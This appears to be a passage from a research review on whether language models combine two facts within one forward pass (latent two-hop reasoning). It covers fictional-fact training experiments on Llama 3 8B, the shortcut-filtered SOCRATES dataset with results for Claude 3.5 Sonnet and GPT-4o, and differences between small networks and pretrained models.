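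The researchers then tested whether the order of layers was the problem. If models stored facts at random depths, about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance, so order alone could not explain near-zero accuracy. To make sure, they trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts using only layers 0–12 and on the second facts using only layers 12–24, but the model still failed. They also trained layer 10 to encode the bridge entity during two-hop questions. This worked on the training questions, but the model did not learn to form the bridge entity for new couples.

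For the prediction about order, this means that the model needs the facts in suitable layers and also has to produce the bridge entity in a form that the later layers can use. The researchers suggest that a model learns "Hay" separately as an output, after "Russ", and as an input, before "Showing". The identity bridge experiments support this, since a task that connects the two roles was enough for models to answer two-hop questions.

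Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose above zero when both facts about a couple appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of two-step reasoning, because a model trained on a document that mentions both Russ and Showing can learn to link them directly.

Replacing one of the invented facts with a real one gave a more informative result. For example, the researchers taught the model that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had already learned who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, nearly a third of the rate at which it recalled the real facts.

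The result shows that the model combined two separately learned facts, since no text could have linked the fictional person to the creator of Scala. Lin and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, but their work leaves open when the model combined the facts. Learning that a person likes Scala might give that person's representation some of Scala's associations, including its creator. The model could then answer without representing Scala as an intermediate step. Researchers could test this by replacing the representation of Scala with that of another language and seeing whether the answer changes.

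It is also unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. One possible explanation is that the model's later layers already contain the necessary second copy of facts about Scala. Ordinary text may often have used these facts as second hops, after a description instead of the name, whereas no text had done this for Hay.

### Questions filtered for shortcuts

The remaining approach keeps real facts and removes questions that allow a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* introduced the SOCRATES dataset for this purpose. The researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of them. This left 7,232 two-hop questions. When testing each model, they also excluded cases in which it answered correctly without being given the first entity or wrote down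 the bridge entity before answering.

The table gives the share that the two best of 41 models answered correctly, counting only questions for which the model knew both facts.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |

A question with a country as the bridge might ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and one with a year as the bridge might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. The overall rates are low mainly because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, so the high rates for countries come from a small sample.

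When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it correctly answered 92.8% of the questions for which it knew both facts. The difficulty is therefore in combining the facts within one forward pass. Larger models did much better than smaller ones when both could write out their reasoning, but only slightly better when neither could.

These rates cover only two-hop questions and models from 2024. The frontier models of 2026 may do considerably better.

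The contrast between countries and years will probably outlast the specific rates. The researchers suggest that facts about a country appear together, or already combined, in training data more often than facts about a year. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, an open model, they also found a readable bridge entity more often when it was a country. This fits the prediction that the answer depends on the bridge entity, but it is only a correlation across question types.

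To measure how much the filtering mattered, the researchers built a second dataset with almost the same mix of relations but no filtering, and also left out the checks for guessing. Success rates were about three times as high. Shortcuts and guesses therefore seem to account for a large part of the success on ordinary two-hop questions. This is evidence against the prediction that shortcuts contribute little, at least for these types of question, but it doesn't show how much a shortcut contributes to any single answer.

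Questions about capitals are especially vulnerable to shortcuts. An earlier dataset about celebrities had 468 questions asking for the capital of a person's country, and in every case the person and the capital appeared together in at least one document of a large public corpus. A filter that removes such questions would almost certainly remove the Dallas question too, since many texts mention both Dallas and Austin.

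The filter removes questions whose first entity and answer appeared together, but the identity bridge experiments show that training on separate facts can still link the two. For example, a university's representation might include associations with its country, such as the anthem. High success with countries is therefore good evidence that models combine facts they never saw together, but weaker evidence that they do so in two steps.

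OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, allows a stricter check. The researchers looked at 110 questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered only 13 correctly at any point. For 12 of those, it had learned the single facts before it answered the question correctly, as expected if it combined them.

### Differences between small and large models

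Wang et al. and Yao et al. used random facts, so the first entity gives information about the answer only through the chain. A staged circuit is then the most compact way to answer new questions. Real entities such as Dallas, Texas and Austin share many associations, so direct links and broad recall are often useful. Training on real facts therefore puts less pressure on a large model to develop distinct stages, even if it is able to.

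Small networks are also trained on a far larger share of the possible combinations of facts than large models are. Their staged circuits formed after training on between an eighth and nearly all of the questions that could be built from the facts. Ordinary text covers combinations of facts very unevenly, which might explain why a model has a staged route for countries but not for years. No one has shown that grokking produced the routes found in large models.

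The failures of small networks do not transfer directly to pretrained models either. Networks trained only on single facts scored zero on unseen combinations, whereas Llama 3 8B combined a newly learned fact with an old one about 20% of the time. Pretraining gives a model practice in repeating and restating names, and Lin and colleagues found that pretrained models already have an ability resembling the identity bridge. Yao and colleagues found that each added hop required much more training data, but the increase may be smaller for a pretrained model. Its training text contains short chains as well as long ones, and learning short chains first sharply reduced the amount of data needed.
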